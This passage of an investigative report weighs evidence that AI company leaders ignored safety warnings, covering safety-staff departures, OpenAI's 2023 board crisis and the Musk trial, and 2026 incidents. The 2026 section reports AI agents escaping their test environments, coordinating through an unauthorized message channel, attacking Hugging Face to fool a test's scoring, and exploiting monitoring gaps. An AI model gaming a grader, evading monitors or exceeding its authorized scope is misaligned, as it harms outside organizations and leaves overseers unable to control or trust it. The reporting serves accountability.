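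There is less evidence about the other developers. Turner's testimony about Google DeepMind concerned the danger from AI in general. David Harris, formerly of Meta, told the same Senate hearing as Saunders that voluntary self-regulation doesn't work, but that is an opinion about policy. SpaceXAI, which owns xAI, did not appear in New York even after the council issued a subpoena, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Few complaints may mean that a company's staff are satisfied, that it has few safety staff, or that its staff are afraid to talk.

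### Paying people to stay quiet

Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticize it. The company asked them to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements and tied these to shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. After the agreements became public and people protested, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

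Terms like these make the public record understate how many people leave over safety. Suppose ten people leave a company, six because they think its products are unsafe and four for better jobs. If five of the six keep quiet to protect their shares, the public sees ten departures and hears one complaint. Long-serving senior staff usually have the most shares to lose, and they are also the most likely to have warned an executive in person. Coxon, by contrast, left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested.

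The release did not remove every reason for silence. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, credited the company for the change but pointed out that it could still fire people for disclosures or sue them for damages. Someone who knows what an executive decided often can't describe it without revealing confidential information, so some of the vague statements about lost confidence may come from people who know of a particular decision. But readers can't assume this, because even the vaguest complaint would then count as much as a document.

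In June 2024, Hilton and other current and former employees of leading AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter whose text VentureBeat reprinted. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter is good evidence that some employees felt unable to speak, but the signatories did not accuse any executive of overriding a particular warning.

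### How much a list of leavers can show

Other pressures make safety complaints seem more common than they are. Newspapers are more likely to cover a researcher who quits and predicts human extinction than one who quits to move to another city. Some people who leave also join or found rivals, as Schulman and Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, and may benefit if customers and recruits think badly of their old company.

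A list of names is also hard to interpret without the size of the group they left. Ten departures are 25 percent of a team of 40 but only 5 percent of a team of 200. Even a high rate may be normal in an industry where companies constantly poach each other's researchers.

The few available figures come mostly from critics. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. Obsolete, citing Fortune's report, put the share at more than half. OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later. Without the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, we can't tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast, though losing about half the group looks serious, especially while the company was growing. Kokotajlo could only guess at his colleagues' reasons for leaving.

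Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a 2026 petition to slow AI development were 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading developers, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies that those developers employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people. The former employees named here would be roughly one in a thousand of them, although safety teams are far smaller and the sizes of most are unknown.

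### Which departures meet the first condition

George Galatis at Millstone could point to an overloaded fuel pool, and Andrew Siemaszko at Davis-Besse could point to acid on a reactor vessel. Most people who left AI companies have instead described a general direction that frightens them. Only three accounts include both a specific danger and a warning to someone near the top of the company.

| Person | Danger | Who heard about it | First condition |
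|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI neglecting work on controlling very capable AI | OpenAI's leaders | Partly shown |
| Aschenbrenner | Theft of models and research secrets | The board | Partly shown |
| Balesni | Models whose reasoning people can't read | A board member and a senior executive | Partly shown |
| Korbak | Too little access for METR | People inside OpenAI | Not shown |
| Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage, Robinson | Unready companies, weak security or careless launches | No particular warning to an executive established | Not shown |
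| Coxon, Turner | Loss of control over future AI | The public and the New York City Council | Not shown |

The three cases are at most partly shown, because each depends mainly on a named insider's word. Balesni's comes closest to being fully shown, since OpenAI's research leaders accept that the danger is real. Leike's is weaker than it first appears, because he and the executives may have been arguing as much about how to divide a budget as about any specific harm.

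All three come from OpenAI, whose former staff have also talked more than those of its rivals. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they took their concerns to at least one board member, so a board member could confirm or deny their accounts under oath.

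## The OpenAI board conflict and the court record

Several former members of OpenAI's board have already testified under oath, though about an older dispute. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then agreed four days later to take him back. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024. The trial, in spring 2026, brought out testimony and private messages about what directors and executives had told one another before the dismissal. This record is the closest the AI industry has to the court evidence that Perrow thought an accusation of executive failure would need.

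### The board's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to the federal court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the founders agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that nobody should run the organization for private gain. They later concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they needed. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could offer employees and investors a limited return, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, it agreed to invest another $10 billion. Microsoft also built supercomputers for OpenAI and received rights to sell products based on its technology.

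The nonprofit's directors still controlled all of this. They could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". According to Piedmont Exedra's report from the courtroom, Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

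By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, were outside directors. Other directors had left in quick succession, which gave Sutskever a chance to remove Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had considered doing so for at least a year but thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His vote gave the three outside directors a majority.

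### The dismissal and the return

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

The board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November, and removed Brockman from the board. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day, and press reports soon named other senior people who were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, according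 to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever says Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and that he disagreed with her. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever says he was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were much more open to it. He says the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other.

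On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. He threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.

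The board gave in on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats and D'Angelo kept his, while Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Microsoft had a say in choosing the new directors. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates, and the Microsoft group vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described this input as suggestions.

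Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, together with three new directors who had run or advised large organizations. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### Why legal power was not enough

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and the law firm that later reviewed the decision agreed. But the board's authority would be useless if the employees quit and left it no company to govern.

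OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Before Altman's dismissal, investors were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time. Employees with shares could expect to sell at least some of them. If the company collapsed, the sale would probably be canceled and the shares might become worthless. So employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back quickly, whatever they thought of the directors' complaints.

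Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Hundreds of people can't usually resign together, because they would all need new jobs and have to abandon their work. At Microsoft they could have worked for Altman again and used the company's computers, and Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had kept control of OpenAI, they could have lost nearly everyone who worked there.

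The directors might have persuaded some employees to stay if they had explained themselves. Sutskever told the lawyers he had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way", so the board apparently had no plan for a revolt. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. The board couldn't count on Murati, its best-informed source, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the dismissal, and she pushed for Altman's return.

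Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they had little board experience. He relied on Murati for much of the memo and never spoke to several of the people named in it. When an OpenAI lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. A fuller investigation would have given the board more evidence to show Shear and the staff, but Altman would also have had more time to find out about it.

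Nobody can say how much each of these things mattered. Many employees may simply have admired Altman or believed that OpenAI's mission depended on him. Sutskever owned a great deal of OpenAI stock, but he said that he was not worried about losing it that weekend and that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. At Millstone, the trustees heard the regulator's warnings but did not use their power to remove the executives. OpenAI's directors did use theirs, and three of the four who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within a week.

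### Was safety the reason?

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that executives had shown the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also said that Altman had misinformed the board several times about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which would have made it hard for the directors to know whether those processes worked.

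According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified at the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" for his dismissal. McCauley gave similar reasons and added that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

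OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and hardly anyone expected it to become so popular. Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to tell the board about. That would be poor judgment in a company whose directors were supposed to supervise it on behalf of humanity, but it doesn't suggest that he was hiding a danger.

The most relevant part of Sutskever's memo was about the Deployment Safety Board, a group inside OpenAI that reviewed models before release. Murati had told him that Altman lied to her about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, needed this review. Under questioning, Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the review or Altman had opposed it. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

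Murati did have first-hand knowledge. In a recorded deposition played at the trial, she said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need the review. She then asked Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". She made sure the model went through the review anyway. When she was asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

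This is the most serious evidence from the trial about how OpenAI released its models, because it describes a chief executive giving a false reason to skip a safety check. But Murati could testify only to what each man told her. She couldn't know what Kwon had told Altman, who might have misunderstood him or exaggerated a casual remark. She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and nobody in the reported testimony says that anyone thought the model was dangerous.

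Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described the episode differently. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, what a board should make of that. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he answered on the assumption that Molo's account was true, and Murati's testimony contradicts its most important claim.

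There is better evidence that an earlier model missed its review. Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Her testimony supports Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation about the same release. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she did not think the model presented a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to establish good habits before its technology became more powerful. The article lists the deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Accounts of the trial differ on whether Altman's false statement to Murati concerned the Indian launch or a separate one. None establishes who at OpenAI, if anyone, approved the launch in India.

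Altman denied under cross-examination that he had created a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It found that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

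OpenAI commissioned the WilmerHale review and wrote the summary, which is the only version the public has seen. The full report remained secret as the trial approached, and Musk's lawyers called the summary one-sided, according to PYMNTS. Atkins (2026) reported in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* that the judge restricted what the jury could hear about the review. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

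WilmerHale's finding can be reconciled with Toner's account. According to the summary, the directors' public statement about Altman's candour gave their real reasons, and Toner also says they had stopped trusting him. They could worry about safety without thinking that any current product was unsafe. A director who expects OpenAI to build far more dangerous systems needs to know whether the chief executive will tell her the truth about them. On the available evidence, concern about safety explains why the directors cared so much about Altman's honesty, but they did not dismiss him for ignoring a warning about a model.

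### What Musk's lawsuit was about

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. After years of legal argument, the trial dealt with two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (Ruwitch, 2026). The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and OpenAI's win doesn't mean the jury believed Altman about anything that happened in 2022 or 2023. Musk reserved the right to appeal.

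The court also did not try to establish whether executives had overridden safety warnings. Before the trial, the lawyers argued over whether Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, could estimate the danger from AI for the jury, but even an accurate estimate would not have shown what anyone told Altman about GPT-4. Molo did not need to prove that a model was dangerous, because he used the testimony about safety reviews to attack Altman's honesty and to suggest that OpenAI had drifted from its purpose.

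The purpose of a lawsuit affects which documents come out. The utilities that sued Northeast said bad management had ruined a plant they depended on, so their lawyers demanded records about maintenance, staff and budgets. Musk's lawyers wanted to show what OpenAI's founders had promised him and who had profited. They found private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The notes are good evidence that one executive had a personal interest in a for-profit OpenAI, but they contain nothing about testing, and he wrote them five years before ChatGPT was released.

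About two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document". A good deal therefore depends on witnesses, most of whom had something to gain or lose. Musk owned a competitor, and Murati had founded another. Schizer estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from his work on the case. Sutskever also had a new AI company, but according to Calcalist, he told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion and that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This gave him a large financial reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible. But his account of the safety review is secondhand, because he got it from Murati.

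### The four conditions in 2022 and 2023

Sutskever's memo was a very serious warning, but he sent it to directors, and it concerned the chief executive's character, not a danger from a model. In the reported testimony, nobody describes warning Altman that ChatGPT, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo would seriously hurt people.

The record does not show a knowing choice either, which would require an executive to have understood the danger and gone ahead anyway. If Murati is right that Altman's statement was false, Altman may have wanted to avoid a review. That would be reckless, since nobody yet knew what the review would find, but it would not show that he understood the danger. Murati's account also leaves open whether he lied, and the model eventually went through the review. No one testified that a top executive knew before the Indian release that Microsoft would skip the check.

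Microsoft's $10 billion investment and ChatGPT's popularity gave OpenAI's executives strong commercial reasons to release products quickly. The company presented GPT-4 Turbo at its developer conference on 6 November 2023, so an approaching deadline might explain why Altman would have wanted to avoid a review. But this is only an inference from timing, and no reported document or testimony connects the deadline with what he told Murati. No competing interest has been shown for any of these releases.

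The evidence on harm is weaker still. The main witness who criticized the Indian release under oath also said that the model did not pose a huge risk, and no evidence of similar weight suggests otherwise. By the standard used for Millstone and Davis-Besse, the evidence contradicts serious harm from that release and does not show it for ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo. People have since made serious allegations about harm from later versions of ChatGPT, but those concern later decisions.

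The case against OpenAI's leadership in this period is therefore mainly about candour, and it is quite strong. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman misled people or that they couldn't trust what he said, although Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. Altman's denial and WilmerHale's view that his conduct did not require his removal are some evidence in his favour, but WilmerHale did not dispute that the directors had lost trust in him.

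A lack of candour towards a board is serious because directors can't stop a dangerous release they don't know about. But a chief executive can mislead his board about a harmless product, or knowingly release a dangerous one with the board's informed approval. These two kinds of misconduct overlap when he conceals the danger itself, as a TEPCO official was accused of doing with the cracks at its reactors. If Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion or failed to mention a launch, it doesn't follow that he knew of a comparable danger.

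### Other inquiries and other developers

Government investigators could still obtain the documents that Musk's lawyers had no reason to seek. On 30 September 2026, a US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can order companies to hand over internal records, though it generally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case. The same month, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Axios. Senate committees can subpoena documents and publish them, but investigators looking into that attack may have little reason to ask what Altman told Murati in 2023.

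The FTC's investigation is more useful for comparing companies because it covers several of them. There appears to be no comparable testimony about how top executives and directors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta handled safety reviews. False statements in Anthropic's prospectus carry legal penalties, but the company's lawyers wrote it for investors, and it contains no private messages between executives about whether a model was ready.

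xAI came closer, because Musk chose to present himself in court as a defender of AI safety. He argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He then lost a fight to keep xAI's own safety record out of the questioning, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell, whom Musk's side had called as a witness, to say that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She called this a "speculative opinion", and she had worked at only one of the two companies she was comparing.

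## Incidents, pauses and withheld releases in 2026

None of the witnesses at the OpenAI trial called the models they discussed seriously dangerous. The danger was real in 2026, when AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers during tests run by the agents' developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then stopped some of their work or delayed a model, which slowed them down and probably cost them money. The events of 2026 are therefore both the most serious evidence of executive failure in the AI industry and the best evidence against it.

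### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The attack on Hugging Face began with a routine test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. In July the agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI asked two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

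According to OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, agents in training began leaving each other messages in mid-May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw examples of both behaviours around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop.

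On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its software.

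Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's account suggests that information wasn't passed up to its leaders. Responders knew about the agents' message channel on 27 June, but more than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still didn't know about it or how much it mattered. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If this account is complete, this was an ordinary organizational failure in which nobody at the top chose to ignore the early signals, though OpenAI conceded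 that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

However, OpenAI wrote this account itself, and it is more about the people who handle incidents than about Altman or Brockman. METR and Redwood could not check the most important part, the decisions made in May and June when staff first saw the warning signs, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI could also have noticed signs that its report doesn't describe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this activity. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. His discovery shows that OpenAI missed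 an opportunity, but not that any executive knew about it.

### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller ones had resumed, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

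OpenAI restarted the largest training run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations six days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative. Astra can hardly have come out of the restarted run, so the six-day gap is less suspicious than it looks. The model's monitorability is more troubling. OpenAI itself called Astra "less monitorable", as Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company, and released it less than two months after an attack that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to catch.

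The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI disclosed the pause by 25 September.

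The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. OpenAI had made the pause public, but it trained its most capable models for three weeks before announcing the restart.

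OpenAI did use the time to look for weaknesses. It had teams of agents attack its training systems, where some services still had outside connections for purposes such as keeping records. In almost all of these services, the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access. But on 22 October METR and Redwood said they had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

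On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

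### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that one of the models had published harmful software, which ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

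Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that an incident had occurred during a test in May. Meta's incident involved a misconfiguration by a partner. Meta also delayed its Muse model, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to advertise Meta's restraint. The delay still counts in Meta's favour, because the company could have released the model and said nothing.

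Four companies made similar mistakes, so OpenAI's executives may not have been unusually reckless. Experts told the New York Times that OpenAI's incidents were the most troubling, and the newspaper counted about a dozen, the largest known number. But OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past behaviour and has notified more than 100 organizations. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents, so these counts can't show which developer is the most careless.

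### How long it took to tell people

For OpenAI, it is possible to compare when staff learned of an incident with when the company told the people affected or the public.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI's staff knew | When OpenAI told others | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training reach the internet | By 26 May | Around 26 May | 26 August, in its incident report | About three months |
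| Access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 10 to 40 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | One day at most |
| Agents take over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the press reported it | By 7 September, after Reuters reported it | Weeks |
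| Agent in training contacts a chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | Up to five days |

OpenAI told others about the Hugging Face attack sooner than it did about other incidents, but it had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, and the two companies soon found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

The German wiki incident is the most damaging case for OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks that agents had targeted the site, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. If those employees are right, some of OpenAI's staff probably knew about a second swarm of agents before the company launched Astra on 3 September, while its customers did not. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that any executive kept quiet to protect the launch,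 because OpenAI may have wanted to finish its investigation first.

The intervals at Anthropic and Google are longer than most in the table, up to about four months, but they run from the incident to its disclosure. Because they include any time before the company noticed the incident, they are weaker evidence of how honest it was.

Late disclosure is a fault in itself, because people who don't know about a break-in can't protect themselves. But unlike ignoring a warning beforehand, hiding a break-in afterwards is not evidence about the decisions that led to it.

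### Do the pauses contradict the accusation?

The pauses are hard to explain if OpenAI's executives always put profit first. A month's delay costs OpenAI at most about $600 million in lost growth, according to the earlier estimate based on its revenue. If each day of the two pauses delayed its products by one day, the 25 days would have cost up to $500 million, about 5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. OpenAI also announced the second pause and withheld GPT-6.1 while it was trying to raise money, when bad news could have frightened investors.

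Most of the restraint in 2026 came after harm. The August pause, for example, followed the July attack on Hugging Face. But the September pause followed an incident that OpenAI had caught within minutes, and no customer ever used GPT-6.1. In both of these later cases, executives gave up time or revenue although nothing comparable to the July attack had happened again.

Commercial self-interest could also explain OpenAI's decisions. The August pause was partial, the September one was short, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during both. Axios reported that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Another break-in during these inquiries could have been extremely expensive. GPT-6.1 may also have been a bad product as well as a dangerous one, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds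 its instructions, so withholding it could have been both safe and profitable.

The pauses still count as evidence despite these explanations. An executive who stops a dangerous project because he fears a lawsuit has still stopped it. But executives who become cautious after a disaster may have been reckless before it. Northeast later hired Kenyon to rescue its plants, but that doesn't excuse what its executives had done. Judging OpenAI's executives requires knowing what they heard before July.

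### Who warned OpenAI, and who answered?

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times article of 29 September reprinted by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and did not deny the exchange in the statement the newspaper quoted.

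This resembles Millstone more closely than anything else in the public record on AI companies. The employees named a particular weakness, and top executives heard about it but gave a commercial reason for carrying on. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wrote about it the same day in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). He blames a "greedy company" for a bad choice and says that its management should be replaced.

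Marcus may turn out to be right, but he is more certain than the evidence allows. Reporters saw messages between the employees and executives, which makes the story stronger than one based only on anonymous interviews. Nobody else can read those messages to check exactly what the employees warned of, and the article doesn't name the executives who answered. According to employees, Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and Altman was not closely involved, but that doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it told its readers.

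How much excuse the executives have also depends on when the employees wrote their emails. If the employees wrote months before July, they probably wrote before an internal team saw agents on the internet in late May. The executives could then have read the emails as a general complaint about weak monitoring, without imagining that hundreds of agents would attack another company. The executives would have a much weaker excuse if the employees wrote in June.

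In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the model that led the attack was a research prototype it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. Pressure to release on time may explain why OpenAI hurried its testing in general, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI ran this particular test with so little monitoring.

Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI later replayed the July attack with its new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay favors the new system, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it improved the system. But OpenAI's incident report said that an automatic reviewer already used in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous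 actions. So OpenAI could have provided at least part of what the two employees wanted. It had switched safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, but a monitor that only alerts staff need not interfere with that.

Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired, raised a related concern. He wrote that he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). His warning was about how readable models' reasoning is, while the two employees thought OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests properly. He doesn't say whether he began warning of this before the attack.

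Outside security researchers give a mixed picture of how OpenAI's executives respond to bad news. When the security company Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey responded defensively, writing that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another group's report of a serious flaw sat in the official reporting program and did not reach Stuckey until a researcher contacted him and friends at the company directly. They responded well.

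The evidence about the July attack meets the harm condition by the standards used for Millstone and Davis-Besse. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into another company's live systems and took credentials and private software. The agents could as easily have attacked computers that people depended on for their safety.

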